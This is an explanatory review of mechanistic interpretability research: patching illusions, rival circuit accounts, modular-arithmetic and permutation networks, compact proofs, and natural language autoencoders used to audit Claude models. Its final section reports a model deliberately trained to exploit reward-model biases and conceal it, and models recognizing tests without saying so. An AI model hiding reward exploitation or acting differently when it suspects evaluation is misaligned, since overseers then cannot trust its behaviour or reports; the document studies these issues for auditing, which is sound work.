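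When Claude says it used the school method, it is translating its own computation into human terms. The school method and the parallel routes give the same answers, so someone who checked only Claude's sums would have no reason to doubt its explanation. The evidence against it comes from the graph and the interventions. Claude learned to do sums and to explain them from different kinds of text, and nothing in ordinary training requires the explanation to match the steps.

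### An effect through a route the model never used

Researchers often want to patch only one direction in activation space and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length 1, they change the target activation like this:

patched activation = target + (p_source − p_target) v

Here p_source and p_target are the projections of the two activations onto v. Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can change the output through a route the network does not normally use.

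Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b. Coordinate a is 1 when the text is French and −1 when it is English, but no later part of the network uses it. Coordinate b is 0 for every text, but increasing it would increase the output. In normal use, then, the output does not depend on this activation's information about language.

Now patch from the French activation (1, 0) into the English one (−1, 0) along the diagonal v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so their difference is √2, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1):

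(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch raises coordinate b from 0 to 1, which raises the output, and the reverse patch lowers the output. The diagonal is connected with language only through a and affects the output only through b, and the network never connects a and b. An experimenter who saw only the results of the two patches would probably still conclude that the diagonal represents language and that the network uses it.

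Patching the whole activation exposes the problem in this example. It turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), which leaves b at 0 and the output unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, then repeat one name and stop before the other, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 correctly completes this with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads detect where the repeated name appears and that later heads use this information to copy the other name. It had found no significant role for an MLP block between these heads, but Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search and found a direction in that block that seemed to carry the position of the names.

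The table compares it with a direction in the residual stream. GPT-2 normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. A 100 percent drop in the logarithm of this ratio would make the two names equally likely on average, and a larger drop would make the wrong name more likely.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
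| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP's final matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the MLP direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect, which should not happen if the direction carries information that the model uses. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect.

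### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions are a real part of how a network represents information, and that methods should be able to find them. They also argue that removing the unread part of a direction is a bad test because it can rule out a genuine one.

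Their example is a small network from the original paper. For an input x, its three hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ normally carries the input to the output. But suppose activations from a run on input 5 are patched into a run on input 1 along the diagonal h₁ = h₂. The hidden values become 3, 2 and 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h₃ had been changed to 5.

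Wu and colleagues apply the test to the h₃ direction, which everyone agrees is genuine. Removing its unread part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly classify h₃ as an illusion.

This calculation leaves the shortened vector with a length below 1, which weakens the patch. Scaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the hidden values 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and the output 5, so h₃ passes. But the illusory diagonal then passes too, because removing the unread parts of the two vectors, though those parts differ, leaves both pointing in the same direction. The test therefore cannot distinguish them in this network. Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable here, though for a different reason from theirs.

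Makelov and colleagues themselves say the distinction is artificial in their small network, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the two directions' roles. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. In their view, a direction that flips only 4.2 percent of answers doesn't capture any relevant structure. Their earlier study of a language model called Alpaca reached about 85 percent on a reasoning task, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. They also note that preference can fall by a large percentage while the model's behavior hardly changes. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half.

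GPT-2's preference started out much stronger than that. A fall of 46.7 percent takes odds of 33 to 1 down to roughly 6.5 to 1, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three such parts acting together would reliably change the answer. The effect is real, but it is weak evidence that the MLP direction represents the names' positions. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results, with about 70 percent of swaps succeeding in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. So the two groups agree on where the information is and disagree mainly about how to describe what happens in the MLP.

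Wu and colleagues' most useful objection is to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. An algorithm that simply returns the answer from the other prompt would produce the same result, and the direction might not work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

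A route is part of the network's own computation only if the network uses it when nobody intervenes. The diagonal in the two-coordinate example can control the output, so it may be useful for steering, but it does not belong in a faithful account of how the network normally computes, because b never changes without an intervention. Researchers can look for this problem by checking whether a patch produces values that the network reaches on ordinary inputs. In GPT-2, the patch in the MLP produced a strong signal about the names' positions that the MLP does not normally output.

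### How many accounts pass

Méloux and colleagues tried to count all the accounts that pass standard tests in small networks. They found the 85 circuits in their small XOR network. They also started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that match its steps under interchange interventions. Both of the XOR algorithms they tried matched perfectly. Together, the two algorithms had 159 perfect mappings onto the same network, not counting those that only covered a smaller range of activations than another perfect mapping.

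The numbers rose quickly with size. The table shows the median number of accounts in networks with two hidden layers of equal width.

| Units per hidden layer | Starting from circuits | Starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping when the search started from algorithms. None had exactly one labeled circuit.

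Rival accounts are in some ways easy to find in these networks, because each learned one simple function and so had a lot of spare capacity for alternative circuits. When the researchers trained a network of fixed size on several functions at once, the number of accounts fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four functions. A language model has to do a vast number of things with the same parameters, so it may have less room for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues agree that the problem might shrink in large models, but think someone needs to show that it does. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

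The counts also depend on a weak test. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers with everything else removed, even if the removed parts mattered in the full network. Bushnaq and colleagues' six-part account of "The princess lost her crown" would pass this kind of test for predicting "her", but it failed when they restored some of the discarded parts. Many of the 85 circuits might fail the stricter standard that Méloux and colleagues suggest, which requires an account to cover all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out.

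### When the mapping does the work

Geiger's group allowed rotations because trained networks spread information over many neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

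- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network's layers leave room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers.

Roughly, the proof works because if every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input. A complicated mapping can then produce a perfect match by doing the algorithm's computation itself. It identifies the input, calculates the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and chooses an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires after a swap.

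The small XOR networks show why the second assumption matters. Network A has the same hidden values for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so even an unrestricted mapping can't match it to the algorithm with P and Q. A large language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions in each layer and rarely has to give different inputs the same hidden values. Sutter and colleagues show that, if one ignores rounding, transformers with random parameters almost certainly give different inputs different hidden values.

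They then tested the idea on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm matched the result of every swap, even in models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complicated mapping matched more than 80 percent of swaps in a random network.

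Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with large probes, and the nonlinear probe in the first Othello study probably had it too. Intervening does not solve the problem if researchers put no limit on how complicated the mapping can be.

Not every attempt worked in practice. For one algorithm, which begins the two-pair task by copying one of the objects, accuracy stayed around 50 percent with every mapping the researchers tried. They think their mappings were not powerful enough. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it with limited data.

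### Narrower mappings, simpler accounts and new inputs

The most direct remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, rotations came close to a perfect match only after training, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance on the task. A match under this restriction is therefore better evidence about the network than a match without it.

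The restriction assumes that networks represent information along straight directions, but some do not. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction stands for the symbol and its size for the position, so a rotation could not separate the two. They knew of no such case for a variable that affects the output in a pretrained large language model, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because the methods used mostly look for straight directions. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complicated a mapping may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

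Restricting the mapping also does not solve the other problems. The diagonal direction that produced the misleading result in the patching experiment is linear, and Méloux and colleagues found their competing accounts without any rotation.

Simplicity is another possible way to choose between accounts, but it did not single one out in the small networks. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more unit. When a network makes mistakes, simplicity and exact fit can also favor different accounts of it. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly except for one unusual pair, which it treats as matching. An algorithm with that exception built in fits the network exactly, while the simpler algorithm without the exception fits less well. Geiger and colleagues note that the simpler one may still be more useful, because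 it lets researchers describe the exception as an error and may predict behavior better elsewhere.

Testing on new inputs is the most promising of the three remedies. Sutter and colleagues trained their complicated mapping on sentences with one set of names. It worked on new sentences that reused those names but failed on sentences with other names, so the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. Such a test would also eliminate many accounts of the XOR networks, most of which Méloux and colleagues checked only near the four standard inputs.

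Quine thought that two translations could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. Most of the rival accounts here imply different results in experiments nobody has done yet, so those experiments could decide between them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that some rivals may remain after every possible experiment, and compare them to two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Researchers can test the accounts on every input in networks trained on modular arithmetic. They can't do this for a language model, so they have to choose the experiments most likely to distinguish between the accounts.

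*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a method for estimating whether two networks compute something in the same way without first explaining either one, and demonstrates it on small networks and pretrained language models. If the method is reliable, researchers could use it to check whether an explanation of one model also applies to another.

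The Dallas experiment compares well with many of the others. Researchers trained the transcoder to imitate MLPs, not to turn "Austin" into "Sacramento", so swapping its features was a more independent test than intervening along a direction trained to produce the desired answer. They could strengthen the test by swapping the same two features in questions that weren't used to find them. If the swap replaces Texas with California in the model's computation, the model should answer "Los Angeles" instead of "Houston" when asked for the largest city in the state that contains Dallas. Success on many such questions would make it hard to deny that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, but it would still leave open how the model gets from "Texas" to "Austin".

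## Small networks whose computation can be checked in full

A network that adds two whole numbers below 113 has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Because researchers can run them all, inspect every weight and compare every output with the right answer, a method that can recover any network's own computation should be able to recover this one's.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm from its weights. The algorithm is easier to follow with 12 numbers than with 113.

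The network first turns each number into a point on a circle. If each hour is worth 30 degrees, starting from 0, then 8 is at A = 240° and 7 is at B = 210°:

(cos A, sin A) = (−0.50, −0.87)

(cos B, sin B) = (−0.87, −0.50)

The attention and MLP layers then combine these numbers according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

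The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is hour 3. Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer, at angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). The right answer scores 1, but its neighbors, 2 and 4, score 0.87. The network repeats the procedure on several circles with different step sizes and adds up the scores, which widens the gap. The table uses a second circle on which each hour is a step of 150°.

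| Candidate answer | Score, 30° circle | Score, 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network for 113 uses five circles.

Five circles have five sines and five cosines, so if the account is right, only ten directions among the neurons should matter. Consistent with this, the matrix that turns the 512 neurons' activations into output scores is a sum of ten terms, one for each direction, plus a remainder less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's size. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those ten directions in the activations, the loss fell by half. When they removed only those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (about 4.73).

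A simplified network that performs better than the original can be a warning sign, as it was with the six-part account of "The princess lost her crown". It is less worrying here because the original's loss was already about 0.0000002 and what remained after the removal could not do the task at all.

Nanda and colleagues also used their account to study how the network learned. The network saw 30 percent of the pairs and soon memorized them, but it started to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a sudden, late improvement called grokking. The researchers measured how well the network would have done at each stage with only its five circles. They needed to know about the circles to construct this measure, and the label "adds numbers" would not have been enough. The measure began to improve while accuracy on unfamiliar pairs was still flat, so the algorithm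 had been forming well before the network's answers to those pairs improved.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this procedure the clock algorithm. They found that similar networks often solve the same task with a different one, the pizza algorithm. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but then take the midpoint between the two points.

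The midpoint of 8 and 7 lies in the direction of 225°, halfway between 240° and 210°. Doubling 225° gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, or hour 3. The hours 11 and 4 also add up to 3. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 45°, directly opposite 225°, and doubling 45° also gives 90°.

The method fails when the two hours are opposite each other. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the center of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 2. The pizza's scores therefore contain a factor that the clock's do not:

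clock: cos(A + B − C)

pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

For 8 and 7 the extra factor is 0.97, for 11 and 4 it is 0.26, and for opposite hours it is 0.

This gives the two accounts different predictions. Zhong and colleagues trained one ordinary transformer and one with fixed attention to add modulo 59, then examined the circles one at a time. In the transformer with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula about 75 percent. With a single circle, this network's accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza account predicts, and it got 32.8 percent of all sums right. With three circles, which each fail for different input differences, it got 91.4 percent right, while the ordinary transformer got every sum right.

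A probe would have found the circles in both networks, although the networks use them differently. Small changes in a network's width or attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

Even these accounts had a gap. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that the earlier studies described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the MLP gets from one to the other. In a pizza network, the MLP has to double an angle. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has a preferred direction φ. The neuron is most active when the midpoint lies in that direction, and it raises the scores of answers near 2φ. If M is the direction of the midpoint, adding up the effects of neurons spread evenly around the circle approximates an integral:

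∫ ReLU(cos(M − φ)) cos(2φ − C) dφ = ⅔ cos(2M − C)

Since 2M equals A + B, this gives the right answer the highest score. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. The weights fit this account closely, and the pattern also held in 150 other transformers.

### A coarser account of both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder rules out most of the candidates, while each circle only counts against some of them. In the table above, the 30° circle counts against hours far from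 3, and the 150° circle counts against 2 and 4. If this is right, the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found such growth in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs.

This case supports the pluralists, since a coarse account and two finer ones can all be correct. But the coarse account does not imply that a pizza network with one circle will fail on opposite hours, so predicting that failure requires the finer account.

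As with Othello, the choice of description can make a simple algorithm look complicated. Earlier studies found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested a less readable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the method of analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵ = 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent instead of by size leaves only a few frequencies and shows that the network adds exponents on circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also finds circles and trigonometric identities in an image-generating model trained on modular addition.

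### Two accounts of the same shuffles

The best-documented disagreement in this area concerns networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a reordering, such as a shuffle of five cards. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same result as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that matches their combined result. The order of the two shuffles matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition.

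Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock account to this task. A matrix can represent each shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, which makes the clock a special case. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer.

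Their evidence was substantial. Two sets of matrices, one of them 4 × 4, explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the output scores, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. They also recovered the matrix of the combined shuffle from the neurons' activations. Removing the 4 × 4 version of it raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. The network therefore used this information, but neither result establishes that it produced the information by multiplying matrices.

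Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a simple circuit that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. Instead, nearly every neuron sorted the shuffles into a few groups, which mathematicians call cosets, and treated all the shuffles in a group alike. One such neuron checks whether the card in slot 1 ends up in slot 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to slot j, and the second shuffle takes the card from slot i to slot 5. The card reaches slot 5 only if i = j. The neuron assigns the five slots the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and computes

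ReLU(value of j − value of i)

If i = j, the result is 0. If j = 2 and i = 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the card from slot 1 did not end up in slot 5. The ReLU also gives 0 when the difference is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. The network can identify the shuffle by making these checks for all 25 combinations of starting and final slots.

Stander and colleagues showed that most of the earlier evidence would look the same if their account were true. In particular, counting shared groups produces output scores that correlate with the matrix comparison. They also tested a prediction that does not follow from the matrix account. If the ReLU hurts performance only by erasing negative differences, replacing it with the absolute value should lower the loss. When they made this change, the loss fell from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹³.

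In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later found both accounts incomplete. They agree that the neurons contain entries of the matrices and that they treat the shuffles within each group alike. But the matrix account did not explain what the ReLUs do, and the coset account did not explain why the neurons assign the particular values they do, since many other choices would also give zero when i = j.

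Wu and colleagues found a small set of vectors that the matrices only swap with one another. The 4 × 4 matrices have five such vectors, which correspond to the five slots in the card example. Each neuron works with one pair of vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. This also explains why networks in the first study learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another. The set they learned less often has ten vectors and needs 100 neurons.

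Wu and colleagues repeated the coset experiments on a network for which the coset account cannot be true, and the results supported the same conclusion as before. Because the interventions distinguished the accounts less well than they had seemed to, the researchers needed a stricter test.

### Scoring an account by the proof it allows

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a test. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but this proof is long and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with far less computation. An account therefore scores well if it allows a short proof of a high minimum accuracy. The proof has to hold for the actual weights, so a wrong account can't score well just by asserting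 that the network is accurate.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the next smaller one, and copy the numbers they attend to. The table shows how much accuracy three kinds of proof could guarantee.

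| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls because the proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points, and three unexplained parts can each change the lead by up to 1 point. If their effects usually cancel, the network is almost always right. But without an explanation of why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a loss of 3 points, so it guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer network. When they approximated several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude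 larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method assesses accuracy and simplicity together. The method therefore partly addresses the earlier problem that the simplest account may not be the one that fits most exactly.

Wu and colleagues applied the test to 100 networks trained on the shuffles. They built an idealized network that follows their account exactly and is symmetric enough to check with a single input. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the idealized network scored the correct answer above the others by more than this difference, the real network had to be right too. The coset account yielded no guarantee above 0 percent accuracy for any network. The new account yielded a guarantee of at least 95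 percent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to run every input.

For roughly half of the networks, proofs based on the new account also guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks departed from that account in ways that Wu and colleagues could identify, such as missing some pairs of vectors. But a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. The coset account describes real properties of the neurons, and a cleverer proof might have derived a stronger guarantee from them.

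### Planted answers and a known chip

Researchers can also test an interpretability method on a system whose workings are already known. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check whether a method finds the program. But compiled weights are much tidier than learned ones, so a method could do well on them and fail on a trained network. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this by training transformers to follow a chosen algorithm internally. The training swaps internal states, as in activation patching, and penalizes any effect from parts outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights look more natural, but a person still wrote the algorithm. Researchers can therefore use such benchmarks to expose a bad method, but not to establish whether ordinary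 training produces algorithms that people would recognize.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience in a similar way in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the 6502, a chip from early home computers with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analyzed it with standard methods from brain research. When they disabled one transistor at a time, they found that some were necessary for only one of the games. But transistors carry out simple logical operations that are not specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function was not to measure brightness. The methods revealed real regularities but not the organization of the chip, which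 engineers describe in terms of logic gates, adders and registers.

Both mistakes have counterparts in interpretability, where researchers name a part after the inputs that activate it or after the behavior that stops without it. The chip study also suggests that complete access to a system is not enough to understand it. Jonas and Kording could record and change everything, but their methods did not give them the intermediate concepts needed to understand a chip. For the shuffling networks, researchers already had such concepts from a branch of mathematics more than a century old.

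### Training networks to be readable

Developers can change the training to make a model easier to interpret, instead of explaining whatever training produces. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Barez and colleagues classify this approach as interpretability by design.

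Gao and colleagues then removed everything a model did not need for a particular task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

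In a circuit for nested lists, the model estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Researchers predicted from this circuit that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and tests on new inputs confirmed this.

Sparse models need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits they found also explain only the sparse models, which may work differently from the models people use. Experiments linking a sparse model's activations to those of an existing ordinary model are more relevant to this debate, but still preliminary.

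### What carries over to ordinary large models

The small networks refute the strongest form of the translation view. Ordinary training can produce an algorithm that people can write down, and researchers can confirm its steps from the weights. Some of what they found may also occur in larger models. Claude uses two routes to add two-digit numbers, and each rules out answers that the other leaves open, as the circles do.

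The methods are harder to carry over. Stander and colleagues note that they had every possible input, a small model, and a task that mathematicians already understood thoroughly. Even with these advantages, they found the work difficult, and it took a third research group to reconcile their account with the earlier one. The networks in dispute had only about a hundred neurons. For a typical language-model behavior, nobody has a mathematical theory to guide the search.

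Knowing one network's algorithm also doesn't fully tell us another's. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on the same task from different random starts learned different matrices, and different numbers of them. They conclude that networks share general principles but not specific features and circuits. This gives some support to the proposal in *Zoom In* that similar circuits appear in different networks, though less than identical circuits would have.

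Proofs become difficult at smaller model sizes than explanations do. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate proofs with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30 percent of a neuron's total feature input. An extra training penalty raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, so part of the interaction between features came from the crosscoder and not from the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026)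 finds circuits with guarantees that cover whole ranges of inputs, but it depends on verification software that is still too limited for state-of-the-art models.

The lack of a proof for a large model is not evidence that the model has no recoverable algorithm, since worst-case errors can ruin a proof even when the explanation behind it is good. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. This would make larger models easier to cover but give up certainty about the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

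## Whether text descriptions of activations explain them

Auditors need to find out why a large language model misbehaved, even though nobody can yet check its computation in full. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gives them a few paragraphs of English about a single activation, and Anthropic has used NLAs to audit Claude models before release. Unlike a feature label, which is usually a few words, this text can describe both what the activation contains and what the model is supposedly doing with it, but training tests these descriptions only indirectly.

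### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues process an activation h as follows:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one position, h (rescaled) takes the place of the numbers that would normally represent a word.
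2. The verbalizer writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads z inside another fixed prompt. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from.
4. The reconstructor's activation at the last token is multiplied by a learned matrix and shifted by a learned offset. The result is the reconstruction, AR(z).

Training lowers the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

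L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

E is the average over many activations and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each. If h̄ is the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Two plain copies of the model can't learn this task reliably, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. After this training, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude isn't given the activation,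 so its lists are guesses based on the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the lists introduce unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's word choice close to what it was after the warm start, because the text could otherwise drift into gibberish that only the reconstructor can decode. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

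### What auditors have found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the NLA text mentioned Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the NLA text kept mentioning the right language long before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the training data.

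This is strong evidence that the text was informative, because it led to a prediction about something outside the NLA. The training data explain where the behavior came from, but not how the model got from an English prompt to a Russian answer.

In another case from the same audit of Opus 4.6, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this.

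NLAs also helped an AI auditor find the cause of a problem that researchers had planted in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers had trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditor could only talk to the model and read NLA text. SAEs did not reliably help.

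The most important use of NLA text for safety may be detecting when a model recognizes a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA text referred to a test in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The NLA measure flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. It rose when researchers steered the model toward awareness of tests, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

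### Invented details

NLA text often includes false claims about the input. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that claims in Anthropic's NLA text for Opus 4.6 are plausible 64 percent of the time when they concern the input's theme, 28 percent when they concern a named entity and 24 percent when they concern a detail. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the text named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. They recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens, since these are more often true.

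In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained new NLAs on three smaller open models. As the FVE rose, the share of claims that the input contradicted or did not support instead rose too, while the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the input. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, this share was between 76 and 93 percent.

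One example shows that a description can be both useful and wrong. The input gave the real name behind a performer's stage name. The NLA text correctly indicated that someone's real name had come up, but it gave three different names, all invented. A reconstructor may need only the information that the passage has just given a real name.

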